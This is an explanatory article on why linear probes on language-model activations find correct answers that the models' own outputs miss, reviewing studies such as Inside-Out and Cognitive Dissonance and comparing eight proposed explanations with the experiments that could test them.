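# Experiments That Test Why Probes Find Answers Language Models Fail to Give

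## What the gap is and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Given a question, it continues with an answer, which anyone can check. Researchers with access to the network can also record its activations, the numbers it computes while producing the answer. They use these activations to train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts, in this case, whether a proposed answer is correct. Such probes often identify correct answers better than the model's own output does. This difference is called the probe-generation gap, and researchers disagree about its cause.

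The gap can be small. A talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, a 2023 paper by Kevin Liu and colleagues, describes a common case in which a model gets about 70% of a dataset right while a probe on its internal states gets about 75%. This doesn't mean that the model has the truth inside it but outputs something false on just 5% of the questions, because a five-point difference between averages can arise in many ways. For example, out of every hundred questions, the probe might be right on fifteen that the model misses and wrong on ten that the model gets right.

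The answer matters in practice. If models store facts that they do not use, better methods might bring those facts out and make the models more reliable, as Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out*. They also see a safety risk, because stored knowledge such as sensitive information could surface unexpectedly. *Inside-Out* formally defines the gap, and most of this section covers that definition, after some background.

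### How a transformer turns a question into an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the description of the architecture used here. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds to them, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

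Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block computes a weight for each earlier position and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current position. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. It detects patterns in the position's vector and adds another vector for each pattern, which is why some researchers compare it to looking up an entry in a memory. Because both blocks only add, the vector after the last layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added, and a late layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

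For a sense of scale, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. The last position is the only one with access to the whole text so far, so the next token depends on the vector there. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns that vector into one score per vocabulary token, the logit. The softmax function then converts logits to probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. (Researchers can also apply the unembedding to a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces with the idea that a transformer refines its prediction from layer to layer.)

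What remains is decoding, the choice of actual text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the draw more adventurous when it is high. The model appends the chosen token and runs again. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is thus a product with one factor per token:

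P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

"The model's answer" is loosely defined, since one run yields only one of many possible answers. Even greedy decoding can miss the answer with the highest overall probability, because the most probable first token may lead to a low-probability continuation.

### What a linear probe is

A linear probe takes the vector *h* at one layer and one position, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds everything up with a constant, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

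p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and leaves the language model unchanged. *LUMOS* (2026) contains a compact version of the usual procedure. For each question, the researchers take one correct answer and one incorrect answer, which comes from the model's own generations where possible. They feed the question and an answer to the model, record the vector at the last token in every layer, and fit a separate logistic regression for each layer. They then score test questions using the layer that does best on a development set.

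"Best" here means the highest AUC, the probability that a random correct item scores higher than a random incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change it. A probe can therefore have a high AUC even if it scores nearly every answer, right or wrong, below a cutoff of 0.5.

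A score can have a high AUC when answers are pooled across a whole dataset because it separates easy questions from hard ones, even if it is not much good at telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Only the ability to rank answers within a question can be used to replace a wrong answer with a right one. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) measures the two abilities separately in reasoning models, using ten sampled answers per question. The probe beat chance within single questions, but its AUC there was lower than the pooled AUC on every dataset, and counting how often each answer came up worked about as well.

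### Knowledge as ranking

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More than They Show*, had already found that a trained probe could pick correct answers out of several samples better than other methods they tried. Gekhman and colleagues, an overlapping team, wanted a definition of knowledge that would apply in the same way to a model's output and its internals.

They start from a fact with three parts, such as France, capital, Paris. For each fact there is a set of questions that ask for it in different wordings, a set of plausible answers (all the names of cities), and within that a set of correct answers ("Paris", "the city of Paris"). A scoring function S assigns a number to any question and answer. For one question, the knowledge score is the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs that S ranks the right way:

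K_q = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer strictly higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

For a single wording of a question, K_q is the AUC over the candidates, except that a tie counts as a loss. K is the average of K_q over all wordings of the question. The strict version, K\*, is 1 if K equals 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single misranked pair makes it 0.

The stated reason for ranking pairs instead of checking a single answer is that a single output depends on the wording and the decoding method, and that a model which knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City". However, a model whose top answer is wrong can have a higher K than one whose top answer is correct. Suppose a question has two correct and three incorrect candidates, which make six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A model that ranks one correct answer first and the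 other last gets three pairs right, while a model that ranks an incorrect answer first and both correct ones next gets four.

The scoring function may use two kinds of information. External scores use only the probabilities at the output. Internal scores may also use hidden activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts, on this definition, if some internal score satisfies

average K(internal) > largest average K(external) + Δ

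where Δ is a margin that rules out trivial differences and the maximum runs over every possible external score. That "every" is demanding. One good probe is enough for the left side, while the right side calls for a search that no experiment can finish.

### The design of the study

The main experiment used the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are further trained to follow instructions. The roughly 1,700 questions per model covered four relations from the Wikidata database: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. The authors chose these relations because questions about them have one clear answer that is hard to guess. With greedy decoding, the models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average.

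For each question the team generated one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. For 64% of questions the reference answer did not come up, so they added it. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged each candidate in a fixed series of steps. The team labelled 1,080 cases by hand and estimated that plain string matching would have found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation, because models phrase names in so many ways. The judge missed almost none. It was least reliable on the manufacturer relation, where about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong. These errors matter because one wrong label can flip K\*.

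Three external scores competed with the probe:

- P(a|q), the probability of generating the answer.
- The same probability normalised for length, by taking the n-th root for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers do not lose merely for having more factors.
- P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. In practice the prompt offered A for correct and B for incorrect, and the score was the share of A.

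If a probe is trained on a model's answers labeled right or wrong, most right answers come from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it does not. The probe could then succeed by detecting familiar questions. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. They used the greedy answer as the positive example. For the negative example, they sampled at temperature 2 until they had wrong answers to the same question, and picked one.

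They also took care that training facts would not help on test questions, and checked this with Qwen3-32B. Classifiers that saw only the words of the question and answer, or the averaged input vectors of those words, reached at least 95% accuracy on the training set but only about 50%, which is chance, on the test set. The probe reached 64% on the test set, so it draws on something the model computes, but it is far from a reliable truth detector.

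### One question, four scores

In a real example from the paper, Gemma is asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The reference answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers are correct and four are incorrect, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Candidate | Correct? | P of answer | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
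|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Under the plain answer probability, "Volvo" outscores every wrong candidate except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" outscores none. That gives three correctly ordered pairs out of eight, so K is 0.375. Length normalisation lifts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which leaves two such pairs and a K of 0.25. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" outscores "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but ties with "BMW Group", and the tie counts as a loss. "Volvo" outscores only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", so five pairs are correctly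 ordered and K is 0.625. The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K and K\* are both 1.

Part of this result is more fragile than a perfect score suggests. The probe separates "Volvo" from "BMW Group" by only 0.015, so a slightly different probe might have misordered that pair and lost K\* as a result. The probe also succeeds only at ordering the candidates. All its scores are below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no classifier with the usual cutoff, it would have rejected every candidate, including the correct ones.

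The measured gap also depends on which candidate answers are compared. If the comparison had included only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scores would have ranked the pair correctly and shown no gap. Wrong answers to which the model assigns a high probability, such as "BMW", make the test hard.

### What the study found

The probe's average K was higher than that of the best external score in all twelve comparisons, one for each combination of three models and four relations, and every difference was statistically significant. The average relative gap was 40%. For example, if the best external score had a K of 0.50, a 40% gap would put the probe at 0.70.

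The gap varies widely around the average, from 57% for Gemma and 48% for Mistral to 14% for Llama. A smaller run on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, gave 12.5%. P(True) was the best external score throughout, and in Llama it came close to the probe, while the other two external scores were much further behind. A study without P(True) would have reported a considerably larger gap for Llama. Part of the gap between a probe and generation is therefore a difference between producing an answer and checking one, which can be detected from the model's output without access to activations.

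The most surprising result concerns correct answers that never came up. For 56% of questions all 1,000 samples were wrong. The paper counts the striking cases in two ways. In 9% of questions the probe scored the reference answer above every incorrect candidate although the model had not generated it once. The second count spells out three conditions: no correct answer appeared in any phrasing, the reference answer had a probability below 0.01, and K\* was 1. On average 7.2% of questions met all three. (The probability condition can hardly account for the difference by itself. An answer with a 1% chance per draw would stay absent from 1,000 draws only about 4 times in 100,000.)

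The probe seems to have learned more than how probable an answer is. In 9% of questions, it ranked a never-sampled answer first, whereas a probe that had learned probability alone would have placed that answer at or near the bottom. Its training could have taught it to recognise probable answers, because the positive examples were greedy answers, which tend to be probable, and the negatives came from high-temperature sampling, which produces less probable ones.

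The practical benefit was smaller. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing by P(a|q) reached 22.3%. When they added the reference answer to the candidates, accuracy with the probe was 32.0%. That is impossible in real use, where the answer isn't known beforehand, but it gives an idea of how much accuracy the models lose because they never generate the right answer.

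Even with the same models and questions, whether a gap appears can depend on which output score the internal score is compared with. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Their internal score was a direction in activation space, the average difference between the activations of correct and incorrect answers, and it matched a logistic-regression probe. On three knowledge benchmarks, it scored 3.4 to 26.0 points below the best method of reading the model's lettered choice in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. In 34 of those 36, however, it scored higher than cloze scoring, an output method that rates the text of each option as a continuation. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, by contrast, the direction beat the output in 11 of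 12 models.

### What remains unexplained

*Inside-Out* shows a gap between one probe and three output scores. Its own definition requires the probe to beat every external score, and the Llama results show how much adding one score can change the gap. Later work has found information in the output that these three scores don't capture. In a task where models judged answers yes or no, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) traced most of the gap to information in the difference between the output scores for "yes" and "no". *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the output probabilities behind wrong and "unsure" answers and often found the correct answer among the high-probability candidates that the model didn't choose.

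The study also estimated K from one wording of each question, although the definition averages K over all the ways of asking for a fact. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples of "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" might appear immediately if the question mentioned a bus. We therefore can't tell from the samples whether the model is unable to produce an answer or just doesn't produce it in response to this prompt.

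The authors offer guesses about the causes and leave finding them to future work. Training data, training methods and architecture may all contribute to the differences between models. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model, may concentrate probability on one answer and make other previously plausible answers less likely. It may also reward fluent style over factual accuracy. Every model in the study had already been through post-training, so the results cannot show whether the gap existed before that stage.

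## The proposed explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have proposed at least eight explanations for the gap, often while studying quite different tasks, from trivia questions to counting the letters in a word.

1. Unequal measurement. The probe learns from many labelled examples, while the model usually answers without seeing any. *Cognitive Dissonance* points this out and attributes much of the probe's advantage to better calibration, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* adds that a probe may pick up visible features of an answer, such as its length, which require no access to the model at all.
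2. Misplaced threshold. The output scores separate right from wrong, but the point at which the answer flips is in the wrong place, so a model may answer YES to everything. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* proposes this for yes-or-no questions, and Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, propose it for reasoning tasks with a few fixed answers.
3. Prompt-dependent recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish encoded facts, which a model can reproduce in a context like its training text, from facts it can also recall when someone asks a plain question. On their account, hidden knowledge may be an encoded fact that one particular prompt fails to bring out. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a related failure, in which models answer two simple questions correctly and then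 get wrong a comparison that depends on both.
4. Late override. The middle layers hold the right answer, and a late layer pushes the output towards another one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, described such a pattern in models whose prompts contained false examples. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, and Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, use it to explain counting errors.
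5. Misaligned output. The activations contain the right answer, but in a direction that the unembedding barely reads. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, also proposes this for counting. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, describe something similar: the directions that encode the correct option differ from those that encode the option the model will choose.
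6. Post-training. Post-training may make correct answers harder to get out, for example by adding new knowledge that interferes with the use of what the model learned in pre-training, a possibility that Calderon and colleagues mention. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found that chat models recalled fewer facts than their base versions even with the same prompt.
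7. Imitation. A model that has learned to continue human text will repeat what people commonly write, including their mistakes. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans created the TruthfulQA benchmark to measure this.
8. Easier recognition. A probe often reads a question with a candidate answer already in place, while the model has to produce the answer from the question alone. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to the way people understand words that they can't retrieve. Calderon and colleagues report facts that models pick out in multiple choice but fail to recall.

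Late override, misaligned output and a misplaced threshold are explanations of where in the network the right answer gets lost, while post-training and imitation are explanations of how the model came to have such a fault. An explanation of each kind can therefore be correct for the same model. If a model repeats a common error because a late layer overrides the truth, both imitation and late override would be correct.

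### What each design should show

Researchers test these explanations with seven main designs, including the following five. An equal-terms comparison uses the same candidate answers, labelled examples and measure of success for the model's output scores as for the probe. Some studies measure the logit margin, which is the difference between the logits of two competing answers, such as YES and NO. Paraphrase aggregation combines an answer's scores over many wordings of the same question. Other studies measure the gap between probe and output in both a base model and its chat version, or use the logit lens to follow the right answer's rank from layer to layer.

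The remaining two designs intervene on the model while it runs. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run, typically one that succeeds. (Ablation, a related method, switches a component off.) Steering shifts the activations in a chosen direction.

Each cell below assumes that a single explanation accounts for the whole gap. Most of the predictions follow from the proposed mechanism rather than from anything its proponents wrote, and some are much looser than others.

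| Explanation | Equal-terms comparison | Output margin | Paraphrase aggregation | Base versus chat | Rank by layer | Patching | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal measurement | Gap closes | Ranks as well as the probe under fair scoring | Probe and output gain alike | Gap in both | No late fall | No one place restores the answer | No more gain than from ordinary training |
| Misplaced threshold | Gap closes once both have a fitted cutoff | Ranks well but sits on one side; one number repairs it | Helps only if wordings err in opposite directions | Gap follows each model's offset | Same answer leads on every question | Moves right and wrong items alike | One fixed push is enough |
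| Prompt-dependent recall | Gap remains on the failing prompt | Ranks well on some prompts only | Gap shrinks | Each model may fail on different prompts | Right answer never rises on the failing prompt | Activations from a working prompt restore it | A general push towards truth does little |
| Late override | Gap remains | Ranks worse than a mid-layer probe | Helps if some wordings escape the override | Gap possible in either | Right answer rises, then falls late | Removing the late block restores it | Works better after the block than before |
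| Misaligned output | Gap remains | Ranks near chance; no cutoff repairs it | Gap remains | Gap probably in both | Right answer never rises, though a probe finds it | Removing late blocks does not help | Push must differ from item to item |
| Post-training | Gap remains in the chat model | Worse or shifted in the chat model | Chat model trails on most wordings | Gap small or absent in base | The two models' curves part | Base model's activations restore it | Push towards the base model helps |
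| Imitation | Gap remains on popular errors | Favours the popular error | Popular error wins on most wordings | Gap already in base | Popular error leads by the end | Activations from a more careful context help | Push towards truth helps on popular errors |
| Easier recognition | Gap closes when the output judges the same candidates | Good for verdicts, poor for producing answers | Gap remains in free-form answers | Gap in both | Right answer stays low until the prompt contains it | Activations from a prompt with the answer restore it | Better verdicts, no better recall |

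### Bad thresholds and bad directions

The output margin separates a misplaced threshold from a misaligned output better than any other design. For a yes-or-no question, the margin is

m = u · h

where *h* is the final residual-stream vector after normalisation and *u* is the YES row of the unembedding minus the NO row. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever *m* is above zero.

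Suppose two true statements have margins of 5 and 6 and two false ones have margins of 2 and 3. The model answers YES when the margin is above 0, so it answers YES to all four and gets half of them right, even though the true statements have higher margins than the false ones. The average margin, 4, is about 2.5 standard deviations above 0, and this distance is the threshold offset. Moving the cutoff from 0 to 4 makes all four answers correct.

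Now suppose that the true statements have margins of 2 and 5, and so do the false ones. No cutoff on the margin classifies more than half of them correctly. A probe might still separate them by reading *h* along a direction other than *u*.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* uses this contrast to diagnose models whose answers are no better than chance. If the margin ranks well, the fault is miscalibration, and adjusting one number should repair it. If a probe does well and the margin doesn't, the fault is misalignment, and repairing it requires access to the model's internals. If both do badly, the diagnosis is absence, meaning there is no signal for a linear probe to recover.

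Real models can have each fault to some degree. Yan and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by adding a constant to each label's score, but their probes were still much more accurate.

A misplaced threshold can't explain every gap, because moving a threshold changes accuracy but not rankings, and the knowledge score K that Gekhman and colleagues use depends only on rankings. An offset that raised P(True) equally for every candidate couldn't have produced their gaps unless it pushed scores so close to 1 that they tied. Otherwise, an offset would have to favour some candidates over others, such as the names of famous companies.

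Some of the evidence for a misaligned output comes from angles between directions. Garcia reports that the directions encoding a count have a cosine of at most 0.032 with the unembedding rows for digits, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so any cosine here will look small. A more useful comparison for the 0.032 is the 0.115 reached by Garcia's probe for the token the model was about to produce. The margin can also rank answers well when the cosine is low. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* measured a cosine of 0.19 in a small model where it did. How well the margin ranks the answers is therefore a more direct test than the angle.

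### Faults from pre-training and from post-training

If the gap comes from imitating common errors in training text, base models should already show it, whereas if post-training causes the gap, they should not. Imitation also predicts that the gap is largest on questions where common text is wrong. Imitation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found on questions such as which record label represents a given musician, since there are few popular misconceptions about such facts.

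Park and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points on TruthfulQA and almost none on science and engineering questions, which is the kind of concentration that imitation predicts. But they tested chat models, and they suspect the gap instead comes from the models' tendency to give a definite answer when they should abstain. A probe trained on TruthfulQA could also do well just by learning to give lower scores to answers that sound popular, in which case the gap would come from unequal measurement.

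If post-training is the cause, the probe should do about equally well before and after post-training, while the model's output gets worse. Comparing only the outputs can't test this, because the probe's score may have fallen as much as the output did, leaving the gap unchanged. Khalil and Mourad found a loss of recall whose size varied widely between models, but they didn't train a probe on the activations.

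Some evidence already suggests that post-training is not the only cause. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found a threshold offset in a small base model, and Datta and colleagues found late suppression in base models too.

### Recall and recognition

Prompt-dependent recall and easier recognition both imply that a model has stored an answer it fails to produce. If a new prompt brings out the answer without containing it, the original prompt was the problem. If the model succeeds only when the prompt contains the answer, easier recognition is the better explanation.

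Whether easier recognition can explain a gap also depends on where the probe reads. In the counting studies, probes recover the count before any candidate answer has appeared, so easier recognition can't explain those gaps. Gekhman and colleagues' probe scores a candidate answer, as P(True) does, so easier recognition could account for part of its lead over free-form answers.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between wordings close to the source text and more natural ones, but this doesn't rule out a benefit from rephrasing. They compared distributions of performance, and two wordings can do equally well overall while succeeding on different facts, in which case combining them would still help. Prompts can also differ in more than wording, such as by supplying the text that originally surrounded a fact, or by giving the object and asking for the subject.

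### Where the predictions coincide

Late override and misaligned output both predict that a probe on the middle layers will find the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. Claims of hidden knowledge usually start from this result, but we can't use it to determine which of the two explanations is correct.

The logit lens should help distinguish late override from misaligned output, because the right answer should rise and then fall under late override but never rise under misaligned output. However, the lens applies the model's own unembedding, so it may not detect an override. If the middle layers hold the answer in a direction that the unembedding misses, and a late layer then erases it, the lens will show neither the rise nor the fall.

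If a late layer erases the correct answer, a probe on the last layer should fail to find it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a task where models had to pick out the correct value among competitors, such a probe still read the correct value in about 74% of the trials that the model got wrong. This is evidence against erasure in that task, but not against late override in general. Layers add to the residual stream, so a late layer can leave the right answer in place and outweigh it with a stronger vector for a wrong one.

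Switching off the suspected layer tests more directly whether it suppresses the right answer, provided that the model then gives that answer. If the model gives a different wrong answer, the layer contributed to the original error but may not have been suppressing the right answer. Venkatesh describes such an ablation as changing the wrong output, which by itself is compatible with either explanation.

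Steering has a similar problem. Adding a fixed vector *v*, scaled by α, to the final activation changes the margin to

m′ = u · (h + αv) = m + α(u · v)

This kind of steering adds the same term for every question, so it is equivalent to moving the threshold. (In earlier layers, adding the same vector can affect questions differently because later layers respond to it.) If adding a fixed vector corrects the answers, the threshold may have been the only problem.

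Park and colleagues avoid this by adjusting each activation based on what the probe decodes from it, but this feeds the probe's answer into the model's output. If accuracy improves, we learn that the probe was often right and that the output responds to the change, but not why the model failed without help.

Fine-tuning the model on the probe's training examples is an even less selective test, because it can close the gap under nearly every explanation. Training can move a threshold, rotate an output direction or weaken a late layer. When *Cognitive Dissonance* fine-tuned GPT2-XL, the model's own answers beat the probe on two of three datasets. Training can therefore remove the probe's lead on those two datasets, but several of the faults in the table could have caused it.

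A clear result in one model may not carry over to another. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026), two model families made the same kind of mistake, often reporting an even number for a list of odd length, but the same adjustment to a late layer helped one family modestly and the other hardly at all.

A single design can therefore rarely decide between explanations, but a combination can do better. For example, the case for late override would be strong if the margin did poorly at ranking, a last-layer probe did well, and removing a late layer brought back the right answer.

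### Which explanations can be true together

Different questions can fail for different reasons, so all eight explanations could contribute across a dataset. Several can also hold for the same question. In two of the models Venkatesh tested, separating the words in a list with commas instead of spaces corrected the count. The override there depends on the prompt's format, so the failure is both prompt-dependent and late. Post-training could also have moved a threshold. Imitation can work through late layers, where Halawi and colleagues found attention heads that copy false examples from the prompt.

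Other combinations are impossible. If a prompt never brings a fact into the activations, there is nothing for a late layer to override or the output direction to miss, so prompt-dependent recall in this strict form excludes both late override and misaligned output for that question. If the base model shows the same gap on the same question, post-training didn't create it, though it may have created or widened gaps on other questions. If a fair comparison closes the gap completely, no hidden knowledge remains to be explained, though a misplaced threshold may still cause users to get wrong answers.

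In their pure forms, the misplaced-threshold and misaligned-output explanations also exclude each other, because the first predicts that the margin ranks the answers well and the second predicts that it doesn't. Testing this requires a set of items, since both explanations predict that the margin for any single wrong answer falls on the wrong side of the cutoff.

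## Comparing probe and answer on equal terms

Suppose a language model has learned the answers to 40% of a set of questions and can only guess at the rest. When it has to write its answers, it gets about 40% right, because a blind guess at a name or a date is almost never correct. When it has to choose between one right and one wrong answer, it gets about 70% right, because it also guesses correctly on about half of the remaining 60%. A researcher who gave the model the written test and gave a probe the two-way test could therefore report a gap of 30 points, even if the probe had found nothing that the model fails to write down.

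The test format can favour a probe, and so can the probe's labelled training data and the candidate answer it often reads. Researchers also sometimes grade probes with a more lenient metric than they use for the model's answers.

### Options, guessing and metrics

With *n* options, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / n

For *k* = 40%, that is 70% with two options and 55% with four. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

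k = (accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

The correction returns both scores to 40%. But it assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If the model can rule out two of the four options on every question it doesn't know, it scores 70%, and the correction gives 60%. It is safer to give the model and the probe the same candidates from the start.

A probe's AUC also can't be compared directly with the model's accuracy, because random ordering already gives an AUC of 0.5. A score that ranks the right answer first on the 40% of questions the model knows, and orders the candidates at random on the rest, has an average within-question AUC of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, however many candidates there are. A probe with an AUC of 0.7 may therefore reflect no more knowledge than a model that writes the correct answer to 40% of questions.

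### A trained probe against an untrained model

Liu and colleagues had already matched the number of options in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023). They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by today's standards, on three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ contains science exam questions (cut down to one right and one wrong answer), and CREAK contains true and false statements written by crowdworkers. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer, trained on each dataset's training split. The models answered without examples in the prompt. The ensemble in the table is a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities.

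| Dataset and model | Accuracy of output (%) | Accuracy of probe (%) | Accuracy of ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe outperforms the models' own answers in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 20.6 points. The two largest gaps are on CREAK, where the models' answers are about as accurate as coin flips.

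The team then fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the question-answer pairs so that the model, like the probe, had received training. Its output now beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ. In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, co-author Stephen Casper said the fine-tuned model also did better than probes trained without labels.

Fine-tuning may be too strong a baseline for a fair comparison. It can change all of GPT2-XL's 1.5 billion parameters, whereas a linear probe has one weight per number in the activation. A fine-tuned model may have learned a skill that the original lacked, so outperforming the probe doesn't prove that the original output contained everything the probe found. It does show that training on the same data can produce a gain at least as large as the probe's lead on SciQ and CREAK.

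Few-shot prompting, which puts a handful of solved examples in the prompt, would be a milder control than fine-tuning because it doesn't change the model's weights. Many papers that claim hidden knowledge use neither control. For instance, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states from a few dozen labelled samples often estimates economic statistics better than the language model's text output. The linear model may have learned the typical size and spread of the statistic from those samples, while the language model had to guess them.

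### Confabulation, heterogeneity and "deception"

An average gap doesn't reveal what happens on single questions, so Liu and colleagues compared the confidence of probe and output on each one. They sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- Confabulation: the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- Heterogeneity: the probe and the output each do better on different questions.
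- "Deception": the output is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right.

The third name comes from earlier work, and the paper states that the name isn't meant to attribute intentions to the models. It is the only one of the three that fits the popular picture of a model that represents the truth internally but outputs something else.

Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of them, and the probe also made many errors there. The ensemble results are consistent with this, since the ensemble beat the probe in four of six cases and so must have used correct information in the output that the probe lacked. Each experiment used only one prompt template, and the authors thought better prompts, especially for CREAK, would probably change the distribution substantially.

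### How calibration can pass for knowledge

GPT-J's confidence poorly matched its accuracy on BoolQ and CREAK, whereas the probe was well calibrated on all three datasets. The paper attributes much of the probe's advantage to this difference.

To see how this can raise accuracy, imagine 100 statements, 45 of them true, and a model that gives every one a 90% chance of being true. It answers "true" each time and gets 45 right. A classifier trained on similar statements learns that only 45% of them are true, answers "false" each time, and gets 55 right. The classifier is ten percentage points more accurate than the model, though it cannot tell true statements from false ones.

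Calibration can't fully explain the probe's advantage, though. On SciQ, the model chose between two candidates, and a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves every such choice unchanged. GPT-J's output was also already reasonably well calibrated on SciQ, yet the probe led by 4.5 points. Calibration explains the CREAK result better than the SciQ result, where the probe must have used something else that it learned from the labels or found in the activations.

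Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ran the closest repetition on later models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They tested 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five datasets of true and false claims. For each model, they kept the half of the claims on which its YES-or-NO output was most confident, then subtracted the output's AUC on those claims from the probe's. AUC ignores calibration, so poor calibration cannot explain any lead the probe still has.

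On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, every model's probe outperformed its answers, with a median lead of 0.18 or 0.30 depending on the type of probe. On three other datasets (film reviews, BoolQ and a test of whether one sentence follows from another), the median leads were between 0.01 and 0.12. For Llama-405B, the largest model, the lead was at most 0.06 on TruthfulQA and 0.02 elsewhere. GPT-J, one of the two models from 2023, had leads of 0.14 to 0.54.

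Probes led the output by 0.25 to 0.42 even in a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, so size isn't the only factor. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models no chat template and no chance to reason, which may have hurt some outputs more than others. Selecting the half of the claims on which a model is most confident can also handicap its output. If the model says YES to almost everything, that half consists of the claims with the highest YES probabilities, which vary too little to give the output much basis for ranking them. The study scored probes and outputs with the same metric, but again only the probes had labelled training data.

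### Has the probe memorised its labels?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They worked on part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The activations can't contain these invented tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

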